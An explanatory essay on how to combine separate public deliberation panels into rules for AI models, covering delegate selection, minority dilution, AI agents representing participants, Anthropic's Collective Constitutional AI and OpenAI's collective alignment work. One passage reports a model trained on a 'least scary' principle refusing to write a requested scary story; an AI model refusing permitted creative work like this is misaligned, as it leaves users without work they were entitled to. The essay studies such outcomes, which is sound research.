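Overlapping memberships make it difficult to give everyone an equal chance of selection. Suppose 100 people belong only to a singers' assembly, 100 only to a city assembly, and 100 to both. The two assemblies and their parent have one seat each. The obvious procedure is to draw one of the 200 people in each assembly at random, then toss a coin to decide which of the two goes to the parent. Someone in only one assembly then has a 1/200 × 1/2 = 1/400 chance of reaching the parent, while someone in both has twice that, or 1/200. An equal chance would be 1/300.

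The solution puts all 300 people in one random order and gives each seat to the highest-placed person who is eligible for it. Whoever comes first among all 300 also comes first in any assembly they belong to, so the parent's member always sits on a child assembly. Everybody has a 1/300 chance of getting the parent's seat. For larger assemblies, the algorithm uses n separate orders. If it draws the same person twice for one assembly, it replaces the duplicate with someone with the same memberships.

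These rules determine who sits on the parent assembly, but not what its members must do with the child assemblies' conclusions. They also can't guarantee a small community a seat. With the populations from the earlier weighting example, panel 5 would be entitled to 0.06 of a seat in a parent assembly of 100, which rounds to zero. With the tree algorithm, panel 5 would have a member in only about one draw in sixteen.

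### How a minority shrinks from level to level

Electing delegates can have the same effect as counting panels. If the five communities were the same size, each would have 20 of the 100 seats. A lottery would give M about 35 supporters, in line with its pooled support. If each panel instead elected its delegates by majority vote and chose people who shared the majority's view, only panel 5's delegates would support M, so support for M would fall to 20%. Support for Rule R (never state a political view) would rise from 33% among participants to 60% among delegates.

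More levels make this worse. Galam (2005), in *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations*, models people who form random groups of three, each of which elects a delegate by majority. The delegates form new groups of three and repeat the process. If a share p of the people at one level holds a view, the share at the next level is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

A view with 45% support falls to 42% after one level, 26% after four and practically zero after eight. A view that starts with M's 35% falls to about 3% after four levels.

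Even a majority view can lose in a federation with many levels if ties favor the status quo. With groups of four, 70% support falls to about zero within six levels. Rule Q (describe the main positions) has exactly 70% support, so such a federation could defeat it if every tie kept the developer's existing default.

People in Galam's model don't discuss anything or change their minds, so it shows only what happens when like-minded majorities choose delegates. Real delegates might persuade others. Organizers can avoid the effect by using few levels and choosing delegates by lottery, which keeps each view's share the same on average from one level to the next.

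### The Recursive Public

Organizers can also pass on summaries instead of people. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, report on a pilot that the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic technology community vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute ran with a grant from OpenAI. It had six steps:

1. The team recruited 528 people internationally, 327 from a global youth network and 212 in Taiwan.
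2. Participants proposed and voted on priorities for AI governance using Polis.
3. Analysts and language models summarized the results.
4. A contentious subject went to a second, narrower discussion. The team asked whether an AI system's answers on subjects such as women's rights should depend on local law and culture.
5. Analysts and models summarized where people agreed and disagreed.
6. The team sent the results to OpenAI and the participants, and published them.

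In the first discussion, 307 of 389 statements had at least 70% agreement. On the narrower question, only 2 of 51 statements reached that level among the young participants, and 43 of 75 did in Taiwan. Devine and colleagues conclude that broad agreement may break down when people face specific decisions. That is plausible, but different groups answered the two questions, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

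The young participants were divided and did not consistently favor either universal or local rules. They voted 195 to 74 against following the laws of a country that doesn't respect human rights, but 144 to 106 in favor of reflecting religious traditions in very religious countries. About 40 people also met in person in Taiwan. Most wanted users to be able to switch between versions of an answer, but they disagreed about whether models should adapt to local culture.

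The pilot provides little evidence about merging the conclusions of separate panels. Only the Taiwan group had a second, face-to-face stage, and no institution had committed to acting on the results. The participants were volunteers, and about half of the international group worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues say they would need a longer project to test how the results of one discussion can feed into another.

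A process that sends disputes to a second round could help M, because disagreement would bring M more attention. But the organizers choose which disputes go forward. When the team used a language model to map the first round, it also kept only statements on which more than 75% of voters gave the same answer, which left 250 of the 389. If everyone who didn't support M voted against it, the vote would have split 35 to 65 and M would have been left off the map.

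### AI agents that speak for people

Few people have time for a second or third round of discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether AI agents could take part in their place. Each agent interviewed one person about a policy, asking an opening question and two follow-ups. Five agents then held a group discussion, each sending one message per round. After each round, another model, the Policy Writer, drafted a policy.

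The agents could say what the person they represented would probably think of a proposal, but they could not accept or reject it. At first they discussed written rules for groups of AI agents and agreed so quickly that the discussions ended at the earliest opportunity. The researchers then gave them the harder task of dividing a budget among four priorities, such as four ways of protecting privacy from AI.

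To find out what gives an agent influence, the researchers ran 5,947 deliberations on behalf of people whom a language model had simulated. They measured how closely the final budget matched each person's own preferred budget:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets, in percentage points.

For example, if someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group gives each priority 25, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

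Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their person's preferred percentages. Agents that spoke later also had more influence. It made no significant difference whether an agent argued from logic or from emotion. Agents based on Claude-Opus-5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral-Large the least.

A second run of 6,000 deliberations, using only Google's Gemini models, suggests how large these effects are:

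| Change | Approximate gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Lowest cooperativeness score instead of highest | 3.1 points |
| Stating the preferred percentages | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |

These gains look small, but so is the benefit of having an agent at all. On average, people's preferences were 6.2 points closer to their own group's budget than to the budgets of groups where they had no agent. If the effects add up, having a long-winded and stubborn agent instead of a brief and friendly one helps a person about as much as having an agent at all.

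### What 68% and 82% mean

Anthis and colleagues then ran a preregistered experiment, meaning that they published their hypotheses before collecting data. The 746 American participants each tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order:

- **Direct discussion:** the person debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- **Pluralistic agents:** an agent interviewed the person and then joined the debate for them.
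- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the person, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone.

When participants compared the three processes at the end, they rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at an average of 7.6 out of 10, agents at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1. The figures of 68% and 82% come from separate questionnaires that they filled in after each process. On the satisfaction questionnaire, direct discussion scored 0.38 standard deviations above the single AI, and agents scored 0.26 above it. Agents therefore closed 68% (0.26/0.38) of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion, which is different from saying that 68% of participants were satisfied.

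The 82% comes from the same calculation for procedural fairness, where the leads were about 0.25 and 0.30. The remaining difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was small enough to be due to chance. The agents did less well on other measures, closing about 58% of the gap for satisfaction in the final comparison and about 40% in ratings during the discussions. They scored above the single AI on every measure, but the share of the gap they closed depended heavily on the question.

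Nobody in the experiment debated with another human. Participants split evenly when asked whether they would prefer agents or a discussion with other people. Taking part in person changed people's own budgets slightly more, by 15.4 points on average compared with 13.9 for agents. If deliberation is supposed to let people reconsider their views, sending an agent instead loses some of that benefit.

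### A public platform for AI representatives

*Habermolt* describes a platform that people can already use. An agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a written memory. It can then join discussions on its own, write opinions for the user, propose group statements and rank those that others propose. The platform picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine also uses. Unlike the Google DeepMind agents, these agents don't talk to one another. When somebody adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. A statement that no agent has assessed can therefore beat one that most agents rank in the lower half.

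By May 2026 the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions from 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more (0.745 on a scale where 1 means identical) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions were based on interviews, but it supports Anthis and colleagues' decision to interview people about each policy.

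Users rarely corrected their agents. Only 8 of the 91 users with an opinion on the platform ever revised one. A correction changes only what the agent writes afterward, so earlier opinions with the same mistake remain unless the user fixes each one.

Two language models judged ten ways of producing a group statement and found the platform's own method the most representative. But its statements tended to be vague, averaging only about 2 out of 5 for how concretely somebody could act on them.

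### If agents spoke for panels

Neither study combined whole panels, because each agent represented one person, real or simulated. Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could also represent communities or organizations, but an agent can't interview a panel as it interviews a person, and the panel may have disbanded before the agent starts deliberating. The agent would probably work from the panel's report, much as Habermolt's agents work from memory.

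Members of the same panel also disagree with one another. If panel 1's agent presents only the majority's view, the other agents won't learn that 20 of the panel's members support M. Organizers could require each agent to report the votes and the minority's reasons, or give each panel several agents in proportion to its members' views. With one agent per panel, every panel would have the same number of messages, whatever population it represented. Small advantages, such as speaking last, would also matter more, because each agent would speak for a whole community.

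Giving each of the 500 participants their own agent would preserve minority views within panels, but a single discussion among 500 agents would be unwieldy. Anthis and colleagues suggest smaller committees that revise one another's proposals. Nobody has tested this, and minority views might lose representation from one committee to the next, as they do with human delegates.

Agents may also stop defending an unusual concern if they drift toward the views their model already holds. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with assigned political positions drifted this way during debates. In their own first test, 916 of 1,000 groups wrote a rule requiring human approval for certain actions, while only 35 wrote one protecting agents that report problems. The simulated people may have wanted similar things, since 69% of them found their favorite rule even in another group's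 policy. Either way, the test doesn't show that agents would keep defending a rule like M that most others had never considered. Using different models may not help, because opinions from agents that Habermolt's users ran themselves were as similar to each other as those from the platform's own agents.

### Who picks the delegates and instructs the agents

A host who chooses a panel's delegates can pick the most agreeable ones, and 20 delegates are easier to lobby than 200 panel members. A public lottery prevents the first problem but not the second. Federated assemblies also offer some protection against duplicate panels. If the same hundred people register as twenty assemblies under one parent, each person's chance of a seat stays the same, though fake people would still gain seats. Halpern and colleagues would start with small communities whose members know one another and let each federate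 only with communities it trusts. That could work well for panel 5, but it might exclude newcomers and people with few local ties.

Anyone who can instruct an AI representative can try to use it to gain influence. Exaggerated demands worked no better than honest ones, but long messages and stubbornness helped. Participants whose agents were less cooperative also liked being represented more, relative to taking part themselves. If everyone learns this, the agents may all become stubborn. In the survey, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

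The operator has the most control, since it writes the common instructions and chooses the model that drafts the policy. The experiments varied the models behind the representatives, but Gemini always wrote the policy, so they can't show how much the choice of drafting model affects the result.

### Mandates, ratification and equal speaking rules

A mandate sets out what delegates may concede. Panel 5 could instruct its delegates to insist on consent but let them negotiate the wording. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* (2026), a proposal for governing AI and data through nested assemblies, would have delegates refer any question outside their mandate back to their assembly, which could recall them at any time. The delegates' council could coordinate the assemblies but not legislate for them. This design has not been tried, and it requires panels that continue to meet.

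Mandates help a minority that has its own panel but can hurt one spread across several panels. A lottery would give M's supporters about 4 of panel 1's 20 delegates. If the panel's mandate bound all 20 to the majority's view, those 4 couldn't speak for M. Organizers could avoid this by letting delegates state a minority position, as long as they also report how the panel voted.

Ratification means that the original panels vote on the final text. During the European conference, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *High Level Advisory Group Report* recommended that the panels deliberate again and engage with the plenary. The organizers planned an event for all 800 panel members, but as a follow-up to the conference. Jones and colleagues think such feedback makes the process more credible, but by then the members could no longer change the proposals.

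Organizers also have to decide in advance what happens if a panel rejects the proposal. Giving every panel a veto would let a few people block a widely supported rule, as with the strictest form of bridging. A milder option is to send the text back once, with the panel's reasons, and then publish any objection that remains. When AI representatives do the negotiating, the people they represent also need to vote on the result, since the AIs can't accept a proposal for anybody. Experience with Habermolt suggests that people won't come back on their own to check, so organizers should set a date for the vote.

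Equal speaking rules can reduce the advantage of talkative agents. Anthis and colleagues allowed only one message per round, yet message length and speaking order still mattered. Organizers could also set a common word limit, draw a new speaking order each round, and give every agent the same model and instructions on cooperation. The researchers suggest a speaking budget, a fixed number of turns that each agent can use when it chooses. They haven't tested it, and agents might save their turns for the end. Human delegates need more than equal time when they face professional politicians, so Jones and colleagues recommend training both sides before they meet.

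## From combined results to a model specification

Whichever method combines the panels' views, someone still has to turn the result into text that a developer can use to train a model. Anthropic did this in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025, and both described their steps. Each pooled the answers of about 1,000 individuals within one process, so neither case is evidence about combining separate panels. But separate panels' conclusions would have to go through much the same steps, and a concern like rule M (protect sacred knowledge) could be lost at almost any of them.

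### Collective Constitutional AI

The older case is an experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process from choosing participants to training a model. The models are long out of date, but the published lists of statements still show what was lost during that process.

The process first lost some of the public's views during recruitment, before anyone voted. The team recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region, but admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter probably excluded a large part of the public.

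Participants voted on statements on Polis and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but moderators kept only 275 statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or incomprehensible statements, along with demands that a constitution couldn't meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity. Which demands fall into that last group depends on what the technology can do. An assistant that can send email could now report a crime, so the same statement would be a serious and contested proposal.

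The 275 statements received an average of about 140 votes each. A community that made up 1% of the participants would have cast only one or two of the votes on each statement, too few to reveal a shared objection.

Next, the team chose which statements to include. Polis had sorted the participants into two opinion groups, and the team ranked the statements by Polis's consensus score, which multiplies the groups' levels of support. It accepted statements from the top of the ranking until they contained 95 distinct ideas. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95, and the team thought that training was more likely to succeed with a similar text. The cutoff fell at a score of 0.723, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each, and M would have been excluded. The threshold was that high because the team matched the number of ideas in the existing constitution,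 not because anyone had decided that a public rule needs 85% support.

Huang and colleagues give a few examples of statements this step removed. Some had little support overall, such as that AI should have emotion or that it should not give advice. Two others divided the opinion groups: one put the common good above individual rights, and the other put individual liberty above collective welfare. Both of these were among the researchers' own 21 statements, so we can learn little from them about which of the participants' ideas the cutoff removed.

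Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not harming or offending people from non-Western or poorer cultures, while the public's had none, although one of the 21 starting statements asked for respect for non-Western perspectives. The starting statements on marginalized communities and historical injustice are also missing from the public's constitution. It does include a principle about being accessible to people with disabilities, so that principle had strong support in both opinion groups. Minority concerns could be included through this process if most other people shared them.

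To keep an idea from counting several times, three people separately merged similar statements and then settled their differences by consensus. The merging lost some detail that matters for rules Q (describe the main positions) and R (never state a political view). One participant wanted information that "reflects both sides of the political spectrum". After merging, the principle referred to "all sides of a situation" and no longer mentioned politics. Another participant asked the AI to stick to facts and not "inject its opinion". In the merged version, the AI should prefer facts to opinion, which is a weaker demand.

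The last step was to reword everything for the training method, which compares two responses and needs principles that begin "Choose the response that". This turned prohibitions into comparisons, so "The AI should never sexually harass users" became a preference for the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". In this form, M would favor whichever response reveals less of a funeral song, even if both reveal most of it.

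Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one with the public's 75 principles and one with Anthropic's own 58. The models scored almost the same on standard tests of language (72.3% and 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the public model was less biased in all nine categories, with a comparatively large difference for disability. Its answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 points less similar to those of every American political group, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often.

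So the public's text did change the model. But none of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles, and Huang and colleagues had no way to measure that. They also didn't specify what the model should do when two principles conflicted.

### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI asked people to judge answers rather than write rules. According to its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), pilot studies with around 1,000 people had informed some changes by February. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the fuller attempt that OpenAI published in August.

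About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 invented requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each request, they ranked four possible responses, explained their choices, and rated and wrote criteria for a good response. They did not read the Model Spec.

To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that reads the document and ranks the same four responses by it. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

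The 80% agreement may partly reflect the ranker's earlier training rather than what the document says. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. The 80% is also an average, which hides the results for small groups. If a community that made up 1% of the participants disagreed with the ranker every time, the overall figure would fall by less than one percentage point.

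OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes:

- **Automated:** a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording, and used the ranker to test it. OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'.
- **Human-first:** a researcher read through the participants' preferences and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether their written explanations supported each change, opposed it or didn't address it.

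The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, for example that participants would want a model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But the automated method can process explanations from a million participants, which is more than one person can read. It is poorly suited to minority concerns, because it selects changes that raise average agreement. If most people would rather receive the funeral song they asked for, adding M to the document would lower the ranker's agreement with the crowd, and the method would discard M.

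The proposals then went to OpenAI's internal reviewers, who weighed them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the participants had not been asked to consider. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the work, lists three of the outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the party or politician, if it doesn't exploit particular people's characteristics to manipulate them | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
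| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of individualized political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | It fits OpenAI's earlier intentions but needs more research and safeguards |

Many participants supported both of the proposals that OpenAI didn't adopt. OpenAI can fairly reply that participants judged single responses and were never asked what would happen if millions of voters received tailored propaganda. A deliberating panel could have considered that question, so OpenAI would find it harder to justify rejecting a panel's recommendation on these grounds.

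OpenAI also admits that it never showed participants the final proposals, so its interpretation may not match what they meant. For example, a participant who ranked a response highly because it was polite may have helped support a rule about politics.

### Criteria for particular answers

In January 2026, OpenAI partly addressed this weakness with *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which used the criteria from the same study to record why people preferred one response to another. After cleaning, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, which they published in two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while the core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per request.

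One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion in the full version, the model should give the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice. Under another, it should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version has neither criterion, but it does include one that the model should mention how polygyny affects gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

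The full version gives unusual views much more weight. To score a response, it adds up the criteria that the response meets, each weighted by

average rating × (number of raters)^¼.

Ratings run from −10 to 10. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 on average gets a weight of 12, which is 6 times the fourth root of 16. A criterion that one person writes and rates at 10 gets a weight of 10. This weighting could help somebody with a rare concern, but it would also let a single participant nearly match 16 others by exaggerating.

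In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new responses to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring response in a little over 60% of pairs, whichever version supplied the scores. The full version matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs, and the core version on 76%. The test can't detect the loss of a minority concern, since few participants would hold it, so these figures alone don't show that a developer could drop the conflicting criteria without losing anything.

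This is still better evidence than OpenAI had in 2025, because it checks the criteria against the judgments of people who didn't write them. But the participants weren't asked to approve a change to the Model Spec. Of the 982 participants, 685 had taken part in the original study, which suggests OpenAI could have gone back to them with the proposed wording.

### Why an agreed rule may not settle behavior

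Anthropic's public constitution included the principle "Choose the response that is least scary." When a tester asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused, while the other model wrote one. The people who supported the principle had agreed on its wording without settling how a model should apply it. They may have wanted an AI that doesn't frighten its users, and it seems unlikely that many of them meant to rule out scary stories.

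*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* proposes a way to detect this before training. Its measure, DELTA, defines the ambiguity of a rule as the amount of disagreement about how the rule applies to particular cases. Each rater answers two questions about each case: does the rule permit this, and does the rule prohibit it? A rater who thinks the rule permits the case and doesn't prohibit it counts as 1, and one who thinks the reverse counts as 0. A rater who thinks the rule does neither counts as 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement on a case is

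d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

which runs from 0, when everyone is certain and agrees, to 1, when opinion is evenly split. The DELTA score of a rule is the average of d over all the cases. The formula comes from the chance that two randomly drawn judgments conflict, which is 2x̄(1 − x̄), doubled so that the maximum is 1.

Suppose ten people apply M to three cases:

| Case | Judgments | x̄ | d |
|---|---|---|---|
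| A user asks for a funeral song that collectors recorded without consent | Ten say prohibited | 0 | 0 |
| A user asks for a song that the community published itself | Five say permitted, five say prohibited | 0.5 | 1 |
| A student asks what the songs are about | Eight say permitted, two say neither | 0.9 | 0.36 |

M's score is (0 + 1 + 0.36)/3, or about 0.45. If the drafters add that songs published by the community are exempt, and everyone then reads the second case as permitted, the score falls to 0.12. The drafters can also see from the calculation that the second case added the most to the original score.

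Scores are comparable only between rules that the same kinds of raters apply to the same cases. They can also hide a minority's reading of a rule. If 95% of raters say that a rule permits something and 5% say that it prohibits it, d is only 0.19, although the 5% may be the people the rule is meant to protect. Organizers should therefore also calculate the average for each panel separately.

Asking people about every case is expensive, so the researchers also had language models invent cases and rate them. For 20 possible university speech policies, the resulting scores correlated moderately (0.48) with scores from real people. Simply asking a model to rate a text's ambiguity worked much worse. In a test with rules that sounded clearer or vaguer than they were, these direct ratings ranked the rules in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

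The study found no sign in Polis data that ambiguity wins more people over. It also examined group statements from the Habermas Machine experiment. People were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements and more likely to agree slightly or stay neutral, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. The ambiguity scores came from simulated raters, and the data can't show what caused the pattern. Still, the results give drafters no reason to replace M with the vaguer "treat sacred traditions with respect" in the hope of a larger majority.

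Models may interpret a rule differently even when people agree about what it means. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had six language models apply the same written principles to pairs of responses. When two models both treated a principle as applicable, they agreed on which response it favored 72 to 73% of the time, compared with about half the time for random choices. A model agreed with its own earlier answers 80.5% of the time, so some of the disagreement was inconsistency. With the more carefully written principles, pairs that included the weakest model agreed about 66% of the time and the best pair 81%, so stronger models may agree more often.

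The paper contains a second figure that is easy to confuse with this one. The researchers applied one list of principles in two ways. In the first, a model read the whole list and chose a response. In the second, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed 73.4% of the time, rising to 78.4% after the researchers filtered out poor principles and rewrote marginal ones. A list of principles doesn't specify what to do when they conflict, so whatever applies the list has to supply a way to resolve the conflict.

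The models in this study had derived the principles from people's choices between responses, and many of the principles were about style, such as using bullet points. Rules that panels wrote might do better or worse. But the result casts doubt on relying on any single model to judge what a specification requires. OpenAI noted that its automated proposals could change with the model used in the ranker. It could have repeated the process with several models and sent human reviewers any proposal that appeared with only one model.

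### Rules, worked cases and moral graphs

A panel can reduce this uncertainty by supplying more than rules, for example a set of worked cases. Each case would include a request, an acceptable response, an unacceptable one, and the panel's reasons. The Model Spec already contains examples like this. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the acceptable response is to write it without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI compares the document to a constitution that needs case law, since no text can cover every situation.

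Panel 5 could settle the three cases in the table above in an afternoon, and a developer would learn more about M from its answers than from its 95% vote. A model is also less likely to generalize wrongly from worked cases, provided the panel chooses them near the boundary of the rule. But even OpenAI's 986 requests cover only a tiny fraction of what people ask, and two models may generalize differently from the same examples. Whoever selects the cases can also shape the rule, for example by leaving out every case in which consent is doubtful.

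Another option is a moral graph, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024. A language model interviews people about what they would pay attention to in a particular situation and records each answer as a value. Other participants then read about somebody who moved from one value to another and judge whether that person became wiser. If enough of them think so, the graph gets an arrow from the first value to the second that applies only to that situation.

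When a user asks for a ritual song, for example, one value might be making culture available to everyone, and another might be checking who has the right to share it. Many people in panels 1 to 4 may never have thought of the second. If they read about it and judge it wiser, the arrow will point toward panel 5's concern even though few people held it at first, which can't happen with a method that counts existing opinions.

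The method can also be manipulated, because a language model writes the stories and a more moving story could get more arrows. If the majority considers panel 5's value and rejects it, the community is no better off than after a vote. Once the graph is finished, the developer still has to decide how somebody with that value would answer. There is no evidence yet on combining the graphs of separate panels.

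For a model specification, it seems best to ask each panel for a short rule, the reasons for it and a few difficult cases. Other panels can then vote on the rule, and drafters can use the cases to check whether a change of wording has altered its meaning.

### Separate defaults

Some disagreements don't have to end in one rule for everyone. Users and application developers can already override many of the Model Spec's defaults, and OpenAI's 2025 report suggests that future work could define several sets of defaults for different perspectives. In a transcript archived on SayIt, a member of OpenAI's Collective Alignment team mentions adapting models to different regions. The report and the remark only indicate interest, and neither describes a working system of regional defaults.

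Rule R, the ban on political views, shows what separate defaults could achieve. Suppose everyone who doesn't support the ban would rather do without it. A single default without R satisfies 334 of the 500 participants. If each panel gets the default its majority prefers, R applies in panels 1 to 3 but not in panels 4 and 5, which satisfies 346. That is only 12 more people, because panels 1 to 3 are almost evenly divided. A setting that each user can change could satisfy all 500, if they know about it and take the trouble to use it.

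M is different because the people it protects aren't the ones making the requests. Members of panel 5 gain nothing from a setting that stops the assistant from reciting their funeral songs to them. A regional default would cover requests from the community's own territory, but anyone elsewhere could still get the songs. If the community runs its own archive with an AI assistant, it can impose M there, but only there. Separate defaults work for preferences about one's own conversations, but not for rules that have to bind other people.

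M would therefore have to be a hard rule to protect panel 5 fully. OpenAI says that public proposals are less likely to succeed for rules with higher authority, and hard rules have the highest. It reserves them mostly for catastrophic risks, physical harm, illegal acts and attempts to undermine the order of authority among instructions. A more realistic result might be a default under which the assistant declines to recite the songs and explains why, unless the user explicitly asks it to ignore the community's wishes. That would prevent careless but not deliberate copying.

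Regional defaults can also harm minorities. If a region's majority or government sets the default, religious and political minorities there have to accept it. The young participants in the Recursive Public pilot seem to have recognized this danger when they voted against following the laws of countries that don't respect human rights. A developer could let regions vary tone, examples and political neutrality while keeping protections against discrimination the same everywhere. It would still have to decide which rules can vary by region, and that may be what the panels disagree about.

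Assigning people to communities creates further problems. A model usually has little information about the person using it, so it would have to guess or request sensitive details such as religion. Users could also claim to belong to whichever community had the most convenient rules.

### The developer's final say

In both cases, the company made the final decision. Anthropic's researchers worked with an outside partner, but the company's existing constitution determined how many public ideas could be included. At OpenAI, any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Public participants have no vote at that stage. That puts both cases at L1 of the Democracy Levels framework, where the public only advises.

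A developer could manipulate the result without falsifying any votes. It could adopt the proposals that suited its business, find practical objections to the rest, and describe the outcome as the public's choice. It could also accept a rule but weaken its wording, or make it a default when the panels wanted a hard rule. Outsiders would struggle to tell this from honest judgment. OpenAI's refusal to allow tailored political content might be a good example of the latter, since it protects people who would be the targets and had no special place in the survey. The same discretion could rescue M, if somebody at the company found panel 5's reasons persuasive.

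Requiring the developer to publish a reason for every refusal would preserve this flexibility and make abuse easier to spot. OpenAI has done part of this by explaining some of its refusals and releasing the participants' responses. To be useful for panels, each entry would need to include the panel's original wording, the vote in every panel, the decision, the reason for it and the evidence that would change it. Researchers couldn't test a bare statement that M was unsuitable, but if the developer rejected M because its models can't reliably recognize sacred songs, they could test that claim, and panel 5 could ask again when models improve.

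The record would have to cover statements lost during moderation, selection and merging, as well as formal refusals. Most of the losses in Anthropic's experiment happened in those earlier stages, before there was any proposal to refuse. The team published its data and the code that produced the constitution, so outsiders can change the cutoff and see which statements would have been included. A developer combining panels could publish the same material and give a reason for every statement it left out.

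A company that publishes its reasons can still give a respectable reason that isn't the real one, and nobody can force it to reconsider. Pretexts would be harder to maintain if the developer also sent the final wording back to members of the panels that raised the concern and let them write test cases for the trained model. In March 2026, OpenAI released a set of tests that uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. If panel 5 supplied the examples for M, the results would show whether the rule had changed how the assistant responds when a stranger asks for a funeral song.
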